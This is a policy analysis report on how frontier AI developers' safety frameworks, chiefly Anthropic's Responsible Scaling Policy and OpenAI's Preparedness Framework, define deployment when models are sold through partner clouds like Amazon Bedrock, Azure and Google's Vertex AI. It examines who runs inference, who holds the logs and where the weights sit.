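# How frontier safety frameworks define deployment through cloud partners

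## How a frontier model reaches customers through a cloud platform, and what a safety framework promises

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Google DeepMind's Gemini models. The developers of these models publish frontier safety frameworks, policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Many of the promises in a framework take effect when the developer "deploys" a model. Deployment ordinarily means making a model available for use, whether to the developer's own staff and systems (internal deployment) or to outside people and organisations (external deployment), but each framework defines it differently.

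Customers can get a model directly from its developer, through an app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai or through the developer's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. These are called first-party surfaces because the developer runs them itself. Many business customers instead use a partner cloud, a platform owned by a different company, such as Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Azure or, for models other than Google's own, Google's Vertex AI. The cloud company calls a model offered this way a hosted third-party model. Much of the appeal is convenience. OpenAI said that selling through Amazon Web Services (AWS) reduces friction over procurement and security review, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI brings frontier AI to existing AWS environments*. Selling through a partner cloud can also put the cloud company in charge of the running model, its records and its files, and it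 is then not obvious which of the developer's safety promises still apply.

### Who runs the model, and who holds what

The developer's control after a sale depends on who runs inference, whose contract the customer signs, who stores the logs, and who holds the weights. Inference means running a trained model to answer a request, and whoever runs it can screen or block requests. The contract determines whose rules the customer has accepted. Logs are stored prompts and outputs, and investigators need them to look into misuse. The weights are the files of numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without screening.

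| Arrangement | Who runs inference | Who contracts with the customer | Who holds the logs | Where the weights sit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer | Developer | On servers the developer operates, often rented |
| Partner cloud runs the model (Claude or GPT on Bedrock) | Cloud company | Cloud company, sometimes with the developer's terms on top | Cloud company | In the cloud company's accounts |
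| Developer-run service sold through a cloud marketplace (Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry) | Developer | Developer; the cloud company sends the bill | Developer, in some cases on the cloud's storage | On infrastructure the developer operates, in some cases inside the partner's cloud |
| Vertex AI, for Gemini | Google | Google | Google | With Google |
| Vertex AI, for Google-managed Claude | Google | Google for the platform, Anthropic for use of the model | Google, which shares some with Anthropic | With Google |

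A developer's own API usually runs on another company's hardware. For example, a 2024 version of Anthropic's *Subprocessor List*, its register of outside companies that handle customer data, named Google Cloud Platform as cloud infrastructure. Whether a sale counts as a partner-cloud sale therefore depends on who operates the service, not on who owns the machines.

Bedrock is the clearest case of a cloud partner that operates the service itself. According to the *Data protection* page of AWS's Bedrock documentation, after a developer delivers its model to AWS, AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into a Model Deployment Account. Each developer has one such account in every AWS region where Bedrock operates. The Bedrock team owns and runs these accounts. Developers cannot access them, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and outputs.

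That separation has not always been complete. In June 2026, AWS documented a setting, mandatory for certain models, that let it keep inference data and share it with the developer. By October, according to AWS's *Data retention*, this was a legacy setting and AWS shared no content with developers. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS now keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and itself carries out the human review that Anthropic requires. Who holds the logs can therefore change within months without any change to the model.

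AWS also sells access to Claude through a service that Anthropic operates. This service, Claude Platform on AWS, processes customer data outside AWS's security boundary, and AWS announced its general availability in May 2026 (AWS, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares it with Bedrock, where AWS operates the stack and is the data processor, meaning the company that legally handles data on a customer's behalf. On Claude Platform, Anthropic fills both roles, while AWS provides login, access controls and billing. Customers accept Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy, as they would if they signed up with Anthropic directly.

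Who runs inference also varies on Azure, but there it depends on the developer. InfoQ (2026) reported that Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's models, while Anthropic runs it for Claude. InfoQ calls the OpenAI models on Azure "first-party", which is right from Microsoft's perspective but confusing from OpenAI's, because GPT on Azure is a partner-cloud sale by the definition above. According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), Microsoft's documentation names Anthropic as both seller and operator of Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's marketplace for AI models. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options for customers. In one, Anthropic's service runs on Azure hardware, and the content it retains stays in Azure, including content that its safety systems have flagged for review. In the other, the service runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Only some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku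 models are available on Azure hardware. Anthropic offers its Fable and Mythos models in Foundry only from its own infrastructure.

Vertex AI, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Gerstenhaber, 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview*), is a first-party surface for Gemini, because Google both develops the model and runs the cloud. For Claude, it is a partner cloud. Google operates the service, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, and can act as data processor, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. But as of August 2026, Google Cloud applied Anthropic's commercial terms to the use of Claude on its platform. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it also kept prompts and responses for up to 30 days, on condition that customers let Anthropic see them. This gave Anthropic access to Fable 5 records of a kind that AWS, by October, was not passing on.

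Since 23 October 2026, Google Cloud customers have been able to choose between a Google-managed and an Anthropic-managed version of Claude. AWS customers got the equivalent choice in May. Michael Gerstenhaber, a vice president at Google Cloud, announced the Anthropic-managed version in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026). Inference for that version still runs on Google Cloud.

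Billing is a poor guide to who runs a model. Customers buy both Claude Platform on AWS and OpenAI's models on Google Cloud through a marketplace. Anthropic runs the first, but Google processes the requests for the second, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic does not explicitly state where the weights are for the services it runs inside other companies' clouds, so their location has to be inferred. A machine must load the weights to run the model, so they must be present at least wherever inference happens. When Claude runs on Azure hardware, Microsoft therefore has physical custody of the weights while Anthropic has operational control of the service.

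### How the clouds opened up in 2025 and 2026

Claude was already on Bedrock and Vertex AI when Microsoft added it to Foundry in November 2025. Microsoft advertised Azure, the third large cloud to offer Claude, as the only one with both Claude and GPT frontier models. Cloud companies usually release a model in stages. A preview admits selected customers or comes on limited terms, and general availability opens the product to all customers under its full terms. Claude in Foundry reached general availability on 29 June 2026 (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026). Other Claude models became generally available without a wait, including Fable 5, which did so on Google Cloud on its launch day, 9 June (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026).

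Microsoft's advertisement remained accurate for about five months. OpenAI had long been tied to Azure. According to Neowin's *OpenAI's frontier AI models and Codex now available on Amazon Bedrock*, the two companies amended their partnership on 27 April 2026 so that OpenAI could serve its models from other clouds. The next day, OpenAI's models appeared on Bedrock in limited preview, as OpenAI (2026) and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) announced.

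Amazon (2026) lists the later releases by date. It added GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 in June, and the three GPT-5.6 models became generally available on 9 July. On 11 August it opened two cybersecurity offerings to eligible customers, including GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specially trained for security work. GPT-6 Astra, which Amazon describes as OpenAI's most capable model to date, became generally available on 8 September. Customers who use Astra on Bedrock do not have to share data with OpenAI. Google followed on 21 October with a private preview of Astra and two smaller OpenAI models, according to StartupCafe's *Google aduce modelele AI ale rivalului OpenAI în propria platformă cloud* (2026). Google Cloud customers do not need a separate contract with OpenAI, according to Teodoreanu's *Google Cloud extinde gama de modele AI disponibile* (2026).

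Within about six months, OpenAI went from one outside cloud to three. On at least one of them, a business can use OpenAI's strongest model without OpenAI seeing any of the prompts.

### The four duties in a safety framework

The idea of a frontier safety framework comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and proposed such policies in 2023. A company first published one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had written one by December 2025. They include Amazon and Microsoft, which also host other developers' models.

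METR sorted the policies' contents into nine elements. All twelve policies included some form of accountability and measures against misuse of a released model, eleven covered the security of the weights, and nine set out when or how often the company would run its tests. For deployment through cloud partners, these elements reduce to four duties.

1. Assess the model. The developer tests for dangerous abilities and decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger measures. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical; Google calls its own Critical Capability Levels.
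2. Apply deployment safeguards, the measures against misuse of a running model. They include refusals, classifiers (automated filters that screen prompts and outputs), monitoring, and the suspension of abusive accounts.
3. Secure the weights against theft and unauthorised change.
4. Report publicly on the assessment and the safeguards. METR's accountability category is wider than this and includes oversight by boards and outside parties.

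Moving a model off the developer's own servers affects some duties more than others, and it affects assessment least. If a test finds that a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, the finding holds for every copy with the same weights, whoever hosts it. The finding becomes less reliable only if someone changes the model. Amazon listed fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) among the Bedrock services through which customers would reach OpenAI's models, and a fine-tuned model differs somewhat from the one the developer tested.

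A model's safeguards don't all carry over when it is offered through a cloud platform. Its tendency to refuse certain requests is part of the weights and goes wherever they go, but a classifier protects only the channel on which it runs. The same model can also have different safeguards on one cloud. Daybreak Blue, the second cybersecurity offering in Amazon's August release, is GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work, and the general version of Sol had been on the same platform since July. On Bedrock, the developer cannot enter the account where its model runs, so any classifier there must either come with the software the developer delivered or come from AWS, and AWS operates it in both cases. AWS must also carry out any account suspension, since that requires authority over the customer's access.

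The number of copies makes it difficult to secure a model's weights. A developer that sells through Bedrock may have its model in a separate AWS account in each region, and it cannot access any of those accounts. It can demand protection by contract or refuse to deliver the model, but it cannot secure those copies itself. A promise to secure the weights wherever they are would cover the copies, but a promise to secure the developer's own systems would not.

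Publishing a report is the easiest duty to meet, since one report can describe a model on every channel. But a framework's wording can easily exclude some releases from this duty. For example, if the framework calls for a report when the developer launches a product, a release in another company's catalogue might not count as a launch.

### A test case

Suppose a developer has a model above one of its capability thresholds and offers it only through a partner's cloud, not through its own API or an app like ChatGPT or Claude.ai. The cloud company runs inference, signs up the customers, and keeps the logs and a copy of the weights.

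The case is hypothetical, and deliberately so. Real flagship models usually go on sale in both places: Amazon, for example, sells the GPT-5.6 models at the same prices that OpenAI charges directly. A developer that launches on its own API takes on its framework's duties there, so an observer who sees it publish a report cannot tell whether the cloud release alone would have required one. With the first-party launch removed, only the wording is left to decide the matter. Each framework, law or report then has to answer four questions:

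- Does its trigger word, whether "deployment", "release" or something else, cover this sale?
- Who must run the safeguards on the partner's service?
- Who must secure the copy of the weights that the partner holds?
- Must anyone publish anything?

Whether a framework covers a release can depend on the launch stage. A private preview for a few customers is external deployment in the ordinary sense, since people outside the company are using the model, but a framework worded in terms of general availability would not cover it. Control over safeguards and weights can also depend on who operates the service. If the developer runs it and the cloud company handles only access and billing, as with Claude Platform on AWS, the developer can apply its own classifiers and keep its own logs, and the partner never needs a copy of the weights.

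## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has published nine versions of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), since September 2023, and their wording on partner clouds differs sharply. The first version required Anthropic to write safety measures into its contracts with partners. From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic instead had to document how models above certain capability thresholds would meet its standards on a partner's systems. The current version contains neither requirement. No version formally defines "deployment", so the scope of the current RSP depends on a few other phrases, most of which are also undefined.

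### Version 1.0: partners under contract

In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Each level came with containment measures, mainly against theft of the weights, and deployment measures against harm from people using the model.

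Anthropic described deployment broadly. It considered both harm by users "querying an API or other public interface" and misuse by insiders, and its ASL-3 deployment measures applied to "producing ASL-3 model outputs" inside or outside the company. A model on Bedrock produces outputs, as does one on Anthropic's own service, so this wording does not depend on who runs inference.

Anthropic called the companies that pass its models on "distribution partners". It reported that Claude.ai, its own API and its distribution partners all used a classifier to spot harmful prompts and answers. It promised to extend automated detection at ASL-3 to the partners' internal use of its models. Its firmest rule was that each distribution contract had to include a mechanism to "bind the partner's use of Anthropic models" to safety measures the same as or similar to Anthropic's own.

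That rule is much better read broadly, as covering a cloud partner's customers as well as the partner itself. The same passage obliges Anthropic to make partners follow its safety protocols "when using or licensing" its systems, and gives the purpose as responsible scaling "for all applications of our technology". A cloud company could argue for a narrower reading, since Amazon's staff using Claude is plainly "the partner's use" and a bank using Claude on Bedrock arguably isn't.

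Other duties in version 1.0 fitted partner clouds less well. Anthropic promised reporting channels for harmful outputs in "our consumer and API products", then gave one route for Claude.ai users and another for users of its API. It wanted ASL-3 prompts and outputs kept for at least 30 days, but a partner cloud's customer could keep them in its own account, where Anthropic might be unable to read them. The ASL-3 security list called for centralised storage of sensitive weights, which is hard to reconcile with Bedrock's use of a separate account for each model developer in every region. Anthropic had no ASL-3 model in 2023, so the ASL-3 rules were preparation for a later one.

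### Versions 2.0 to 2.2: the third-party environments criterion

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) redefined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as sets of safeguards rather than classes of model. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard covered misuse, and the ASL-3 Security Standard covered theft of model weights. Both applied once Anthropic could no longer show that a model was safely below certain capability thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

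For each standard, Anthropic listed the criteria it had to meet before it could claim that its safeguards were good enough. The last item on both lists, "Third-party environments", required Anthropic to document how all relevant models would meet the earlier criteria, "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner's environment". Anthropic acknowledged that such an environment might have different safeguards from its own.

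This settles the trigger word for these versions, because Anthropic itself described a model in a partner's environment as "deployed". It also shows what the duty involved. On the misuse side, the earlier criteria required Anthropic to:

- map the ways an attacker could misuse the system;
- build several layers of defence;
- test generally accessible systems with red teams, people who try to get dangerous help out of a model;
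- find and fix jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) quickly;
- monitor whether the risk stayed within the accepted range;
- set conditions for giving trusted users a version with fewer safeguards.

Anthropic cannot see customers' prompts on Bedrock, so to meet the jailbreak criterion there, it would have had to explain who would notice a new jailbreak, how someone able to fix it would find out, and how quickly they would fix it. AWS could use different tools from Anthropic's, but the combined result had to reach the same standard. For security, Anthropic had to give the same kind of account for a partner's copy of the weights, covering the likely attackers, the access controls and the audits.

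The documentation belonged in an internal Safeguards Report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, used that report to decide whether the safeguards met the standard. They shared the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. If Anthropic could not show that the safeguards met the standard, it had to restrict deployment. The criterion therefore had some force inside the company, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised the public only summaries of these reports.

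The criterion required an account of how the model would meet the standard but did not specify whether Anthropic or the partner had to run any given safeguard. It applied only at ASL-3, and the ASL-2 rules had no equivalent. Under version 2.2, a model that crossed only the first threshold for automating AI research had to meet the Security Standard but not the Deployment Standard, so Anthropic would have had to document how a partner protected the weights but not how it prevented misuse.

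Anthropic had also dropped the rule about binding partners by contract. Under version 2.0, the Responsible Scaling Officer instead reviewed "major contracts (i.e., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the policy. This protection is weaker because the reviewer had to decide what consistency required, whereas under version 1.0 a contract without a binding clause clearly violated the policy. Anthropic did not include this change in the version 2.0 change log, which lists the changes it considered most notable.

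Anthropic's policy left some doubt about whether the ASL-2 Deployment Standard covered customers who used Claude through a cloud partner. It described the Deployment Standards as protecting use by "external users (i.e., our users and customers)" and by Anthropic's own employees. A company that buys Claude on Bedrock signs up with AWS, so it could be read literally as AWS's customer rather than Anthropic's. The third-party environments criterion ruled out that reading at ASL-3. At ASL-2, the best interpretation is that people who use Claude through AWS are still users of Anthropic's model.

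Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept that definition, and its change log lists new capability thresholds but no change to the treatment of partners. Version 2.2, which mainly narrowed the kinds of insider the Security Standard had to stop, repeats version 2.0's third-party environments criterion word for word.

### The October 2024 note on planned safeguards

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a non-binding note on how it planned to meet the ASL-3 standards. The note described four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower classifiers that examine traffic afterwards, and procedures for detecting and patching jailbreaks. "General access to AI models (e.g. Claude.ai and our API)" would get the standard safeguards.

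Both examples are first-party surfaces. The "e.g." leaves the list open, so the omission of cloud platforms doesn't show that Anthropic meant to exclude them, but the wording doesn't commit it to including them either. Near the end of the section on misuse, Anthropic listed "maintaining cross-platform consistency" among several areas for further research. It did not define "platform", which could mean Bedrock and Vertex AI or the Claude.ai website and the API. Anthropic probably meant the clouds at least in part, because the policy published that same day recognised that partner environments might have different safeguards.

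The plan also relied on data from the slower monitoring to update Anthropic's real-time classifiers, and a partner cloud may not supply that data. Anthropic cannot learn from attacks in traffic it never sees, even though it can send an improved classifier to any cloud that agrees to run it.

### Version 3.0: the criterion disappears

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on what every developer does, and that if only the careful ones paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore divided the policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do and industry-wide recommendations it does not commit to following alone.

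Anthropic removed the third-party environments criterion in version 3.0 without noting the removal in the change log, where it describes the version only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate announcement. It probably dropped the criterion along with its lists of specific controls. In an appendix, Anthropic explained that it had found such lists too rigid for future levels of capability and now preferred to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. Nothing suggests that it singled out partner clouds, but it did not replace the criterion with another rule about them.

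Later versions have not restored it. According to the summaries on Anthropic's RSP updates page, versions 3.1 to 3.3 clarified the threshold for automated AI research, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews, revised a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and changed the rules on reporting between Risk Reports. The most recent version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, has no equivalent among its rules on reporting and governance.

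In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, Holden Karnofsky expected some readers to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP. Readers who relied on the partner criterion in January 2026 were likewise relying on wording that could be withdrawn, which Anthropic did in February.

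The argument that the criterion survives indirectly is weak. It rests on Anthropic's promise to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. If the old ASL-3 standards included an account of partner environments, dropping that account looks like a step back. But Anthropic does not include documentation of partner environments in its list of the protections, which covers classifiers, access controls for trusted users, red-teaming, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, threat intelligence, and security controls. Anthropic also reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust.

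### The terms now in use

Most of the public commitments in version 3.4 take the form of Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report describes its models' capabilities, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report covers "all publicly deployed models" as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with certain internally deployed models that pose significantly more risk than those in earlier reports. Anthropic does not define "publicly deployed" or "internally deployed".

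A model that anyone with an AWS account can use is publicly deployed in any ordinary sense. The only textual argument against this is that Anthropic writes "when we publicly deploy a model", and on Bedrock AWS puts the model into service. But Anthropic supplies the model for that purpose under an agreement, and the RSP calls such agreements "deployment partnerships", which suggests that they result in deployment.

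A Risk Report must describe the safeguards for every model it covers, and these descriptions can bring partner clouds back within the policy's scope. Once a safeguard is described, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later Risk Report. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

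If a Risk Report stated that Anthropic's classifiers screened all Claude traffic on Vertex AI, Anthropic would have to keep them running or disclose that it had stopped. If the report described classifiers only on Claude.ai and Anthropic's own API, the rule would create no duty for Vertex AI. Anthropic's duties on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry therefore depend more on what each report includes about those platforms than on the RSP itself.

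The rule also lets Anthropic change a safeguard and report the change afterwards, possibly months later, and only if the change is noteworthy. It applies to "our future practices", so it is unclear whether it covers changes made by a cloud company. AWS's 2026 change to its data-sharing rules is an example. If a Risk Report had relied on Anthropic seeing inference data from Bedrock, the better reading is that Anthropic would have to report losing that access, because the safeguard would no longer work as described. Someone reading the rule narrowly could argue that the practice was always AWS's, not Anthropic's.

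Anthropic expects to redact some details about organisations it works with from the public version of a Risk Report, and it lists contractual obligations to third parties among the reasons. It will disclose that each redaction exists and aims to explain it briefly. Anthropic might still have to leave out how a cloud company protects the model weights because of a contract.

In its recommendations for industry, Anthropic writes that at the first chemical and biological threshold, a developer should be able to argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe through "usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Elsewhere in the same table, Anthropic contrasts product surfaces with "internal tools that are less restricted". That contrast supports reading "product surfaces" as whatever outside users get, including Claude on Bedrock,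 rather than only the developer's own product, which would leave out Bedrock as a product of AWS.

Even on the broad reading, Anthropic has no firm duty. It expects to meet this recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, and it does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. In its own plan, Anthropic makes a promise about ASL-3 protections but does not name any channel, first-party or otherwise. According to a footnote, that part of the table only summarises commitments from other sections and related documents. Readers must again consult the Risk Reports for details of where a classifier runs.

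The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts. Versions 2.0 and 2.2 followed that term with "(i.e., deployment partnerships)", but Anthropic has written "e.g." since version 3.0, so the review now covers other kinds of contract too. The standard for reviewing a cloud contract has become less clear. Before February 2026, the obvious test was whether the contract let Anthropic meet the third-party environments criterion. Now the officer has to infer a test from the general promises, and nothing requires Anthropic to publish the result.

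The same officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In version 2.2, Anthropic added that it would aim to clarify any unintentional ambiguity in the policy in the next update. Version 3.0 has no such statement, so Anthropic could decide internally what "publicly deployed" means without telling readers.

### Releases to selected customers

The meaning of "publicly" matters most when Anthropic gives a model to people who are neither its staff nor the general public. The leading example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered to selected customers, including through partner clouds.

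Earlier versions dealt with selective access more directly. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to offer potentially catastrophic capabilities to "a select group of vetted users" if it could do so safely and with sufficient oversight. In versions 2.0 and 2.2, the trusted-users criterion allowed Anthropic to relax some safeguards if vetting, monitoring and other controls gave equivalent assurance. Because the trusted-users criterion was listed before the one on third-party environments, Anthropic also had to document how it would meet it on a partner's cloud.

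In a 2025 footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that if it did not deploy a model publicly but proceeded with "training or limited deployments", it would probably share the evaluation details with a US government body instead of publishing them. So Anthropic recognised a kind of deployment that was neither public nor confined to its own staff, and it expected to publish less about it.

Version 3.4 mentions only public and internal deployment. This could mean that the two categories cover everything, so a release to any outsider is public. That reading has decent support. When Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, it described them as quantifying risk "across all our deployed models", with no exception for restricted ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside account of the rewrite, describes the reports' scope using the same two categories. The broad reading also suits the reports'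 purpose, since outside customers can misuse a model however many of them there are.

The wording favors the narrow reading, though. "Publicly" ordinarily means open to the public. Anthropic could have written "externally", as it did in version 1.0, and it had distinguished limited deployments from public ones nine months before the rewrite. The current version also uses "deployment" without a qualifier in the conditions for delaying a model, so the qualifier in the scope of Risk Reports is presumably meant to narrow the term. On the narrow reading, a release like Mythos Preview is neither public nor internal, and Anthropic has no rule for it.

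When selected customers are using a model, Anthropic's staff will almost always be using it too, so the model will also be internally deployed. A Risk Report must cover an internally deployed model if Anthropic determines that it could pose risks from sabotage by the model itself, or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. If Anthropic makes a similar determination by comparing the model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of the new model within 30 days.

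However, the test for internal models no longer covers misuse by outsiders. In version 3.0, Anthropic counted an internal model if it posed significant additional risk under any of the policy's thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. By version 3.4, it had limited the test to misalignment and automated research. That limit makes sense for a model that only employees can use, because outsiders have no access to it, but much less sense for one that selected customers can use through another company's cloud. If Anthropic took the narrow view, its Risk Reports could leave out a restricted model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but posed no more risk of sabotage than its predecessors and was no better at AI research. They could also leave out a model restricted for its hacking skills, because version 3.4 has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

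Anthropic may also include a model in a Risk Report voluntarily, and doing so "does not expand the commitments". A report on a restricted model is therefore useful to readers but does not show that the policy required it.

### The test case

In this version of the test case, the developer is Anthropic, and its model has crossed the first chemical and biological threshold. The model is sold only through a partner's cloud. It is assumed to be generally available there, which avoids the doubt about restricted releases. The strongest readings of version 3.4 on each side follow.

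| Duty | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | Any cloud customer can use the model, so it is publicly deployed and the next Risk Report must include evaluations of it | Anthropic's duties follow its own launches, and here the cloud company launched the service |
| Apply deployment safeguards | The ASL-3 promise follows the model's abilities and has no exception for partner clouds | Anthropic promises to maintain protections without promising to run them on every channel |
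| Secure the weights | A thief who steals the partner's copy can do as much harm as one who steals Anthropic's | Anthropic promises controls on its own systems, and the partner secures its own copy |
| Report publicly | The model must appear in the next Risk Report, and sooner if it is significantly more capable than earlier models | Anthropic need not report on another company's launch |

The broad reading is clearly better supported for assessment, for the reasons already given about deployment partnerships. But the duty to assess models now depends more on deployment than it did before. Under version 2.2, Anthropic tested models routinely, whether or not it planned to release them, and carried out a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with algorithmic improvements) or six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.4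 has no such schedule, and it ties the written duty to evaluate a model to that model's inclusion in a Risk Report.

The broad reading also makes more sense for safeguards, at least in the unusual case where Anthropic sells a model only through a cloud partner. If the ASL-3 promise covered only first-party surfaces such as Claude.ai, a model above the threshold could go on sale with none of the promised classifiers, which Anthropic can hardly have meant. The narrow reading is more plausible when a model is on both Anthropic's API and Bedrock, because the protections would at least exist on the API.

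The policy still does not specify who has to run the safeguards. Version 1.0 would have required a contract binding the partner, and version 2.2 would have required a written explanation of the arrangement. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to describe the model's safeguards and discuss how effective they are, but a report could do this in very general terms.

The hardest question is whether Anthropic's security commitments cover the partner's copy of the weights. The narrow reading, that the commitments cover only Anthropic's own systems, is absurd for classifiers but not for weights, because the commitments would still protect Anthropic's own copy. The ASL-3 protections include "a number of noteworthy security controls", with no statement of whose machines they cover. The industry recommendation, which Anthropic expects to meet, supports the broad reading because it refers to theft of weights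 wherever they are stored. Version 2.2 would have settled the question because its Security Standard expressly mentioned the partner's environment, which the current wording omits.

The model must be covered in a Risk Report, but perhaps not soon after its release. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and notes that they do not accompany each new model. It must publish a separate analysis around the time of release only if it judges the model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. If the model is only as capable as its predecessors, customers could be using it on the partner's cloud for months before the RSP required Anthropic to publish anything about it. Statutes may set earlier deadlines, and Anthropic addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

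## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has published two versions of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The first, a beta from December 2023, defined deployment broadly enough to include a partner cloud. Version 2, from April 2025, dropped that definition without replacing it. Version 2 probably still covers a sale through Azure or Bedrock, but most of its examples of safeguards against misuse assume that OpenAI runs the service itself.

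### The 2023 definition

A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines deployment as "the spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact". "Spectrum of ways" puts no limit on the channel, so an app, an API and a listing in another company's catalogue all qualify. Impact is "external" if it affects anyone outside OpenAI, including a bank that uses GPT on Azure, whichever company signed the bank's contract. OpenAI releases a model when it supplies it to Microsoft to sell on Azure, even though Microsoft is the one that offers it to customers there.

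The footnote defines deployment "in this case" and is attached to a sentence in the introduction about OpenAI's practical experience, so a strict reader could apply it only to that sentence. But OpenAI gave no other definition, and at least one early reader applied it to the whole document. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from the footnote that OpenAI's deployment commitments covered only external deployment, though it acknowledged that OpenAI had not made this explicit. The post contrasted this with Anthropic's policy, which also covered internal use. On that reading, OpenAI's commitments covered deployment to cloud customers but not use by its own staff.

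The definition mattered because the beta limited which models OpenAI could deploy. OpenAI would score each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigations, and would deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigations. Under the footnote's definition, a model that still scored high after mitigations could not be sold through Azure or ChatGPT. Testing did not depend on a sale, since OpenAI planned to run evaluations before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled.

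The beta also contains OpenAI's only reference to companies that distribute its models. OpenAI listed "alerting distribution partners" as a possible mitigation, along with refusals and restricting deployment to trusted users. This was weak protection because OpenAI wrote only that its mitigations "might" include such alerts. Three months earlier, Anthropic had promised to bind its partners by contract.

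The Preparedness Framework also suggests that OpenAI might deploy a model with high risk before mitigations only into "restricted environments", with technical controls that "allow us to moderate the model's capabilities". A partner's cloud could be a restricted environment, but the suggestion fits less well there because "us" means OpenAI, and on Bedrock AWS would have to operate those controls.

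### What version 2 covers, and when OpenAI tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal document on how a deployment could lead to severe harm, what would prevent that, and how much risk remains. OpenAI gives four examples of what it covers:

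- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system, meaning one that carries out tasks by itself, that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally;
- any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, that makes the existing reports no longer reasonably applicable;
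- updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

OpenAI does not define "deploy" in version 2. The twelve key changes described in its change log do not include the removal of the 2023 definition. OpenAI now clearly uses the word more broadly. It writes of agents "deployed only internally", so internal use must be a kind of deployment, and the complaint in the forum post no longer applies to the policy's scope. For external deployment, readers have to rely on the word's ordinary meaning, which includes making a model available to a partner cloud's customers.

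The best textual argument against that reading is that, when OpenAI judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from "non-OpenAI deployments" of models that have crossed the thresholds. If GPT on Bedrock were AWS's deployment, it would be part of this background risk, and OpenAI would have no duty to control it. The context makes this implausible, because OpenAI says it would judge those deployments partly by public evidence of their safeguards, as a company would study a competitor's model rather than one it supplied, and the next part of the framework also concerns releases by other developers.

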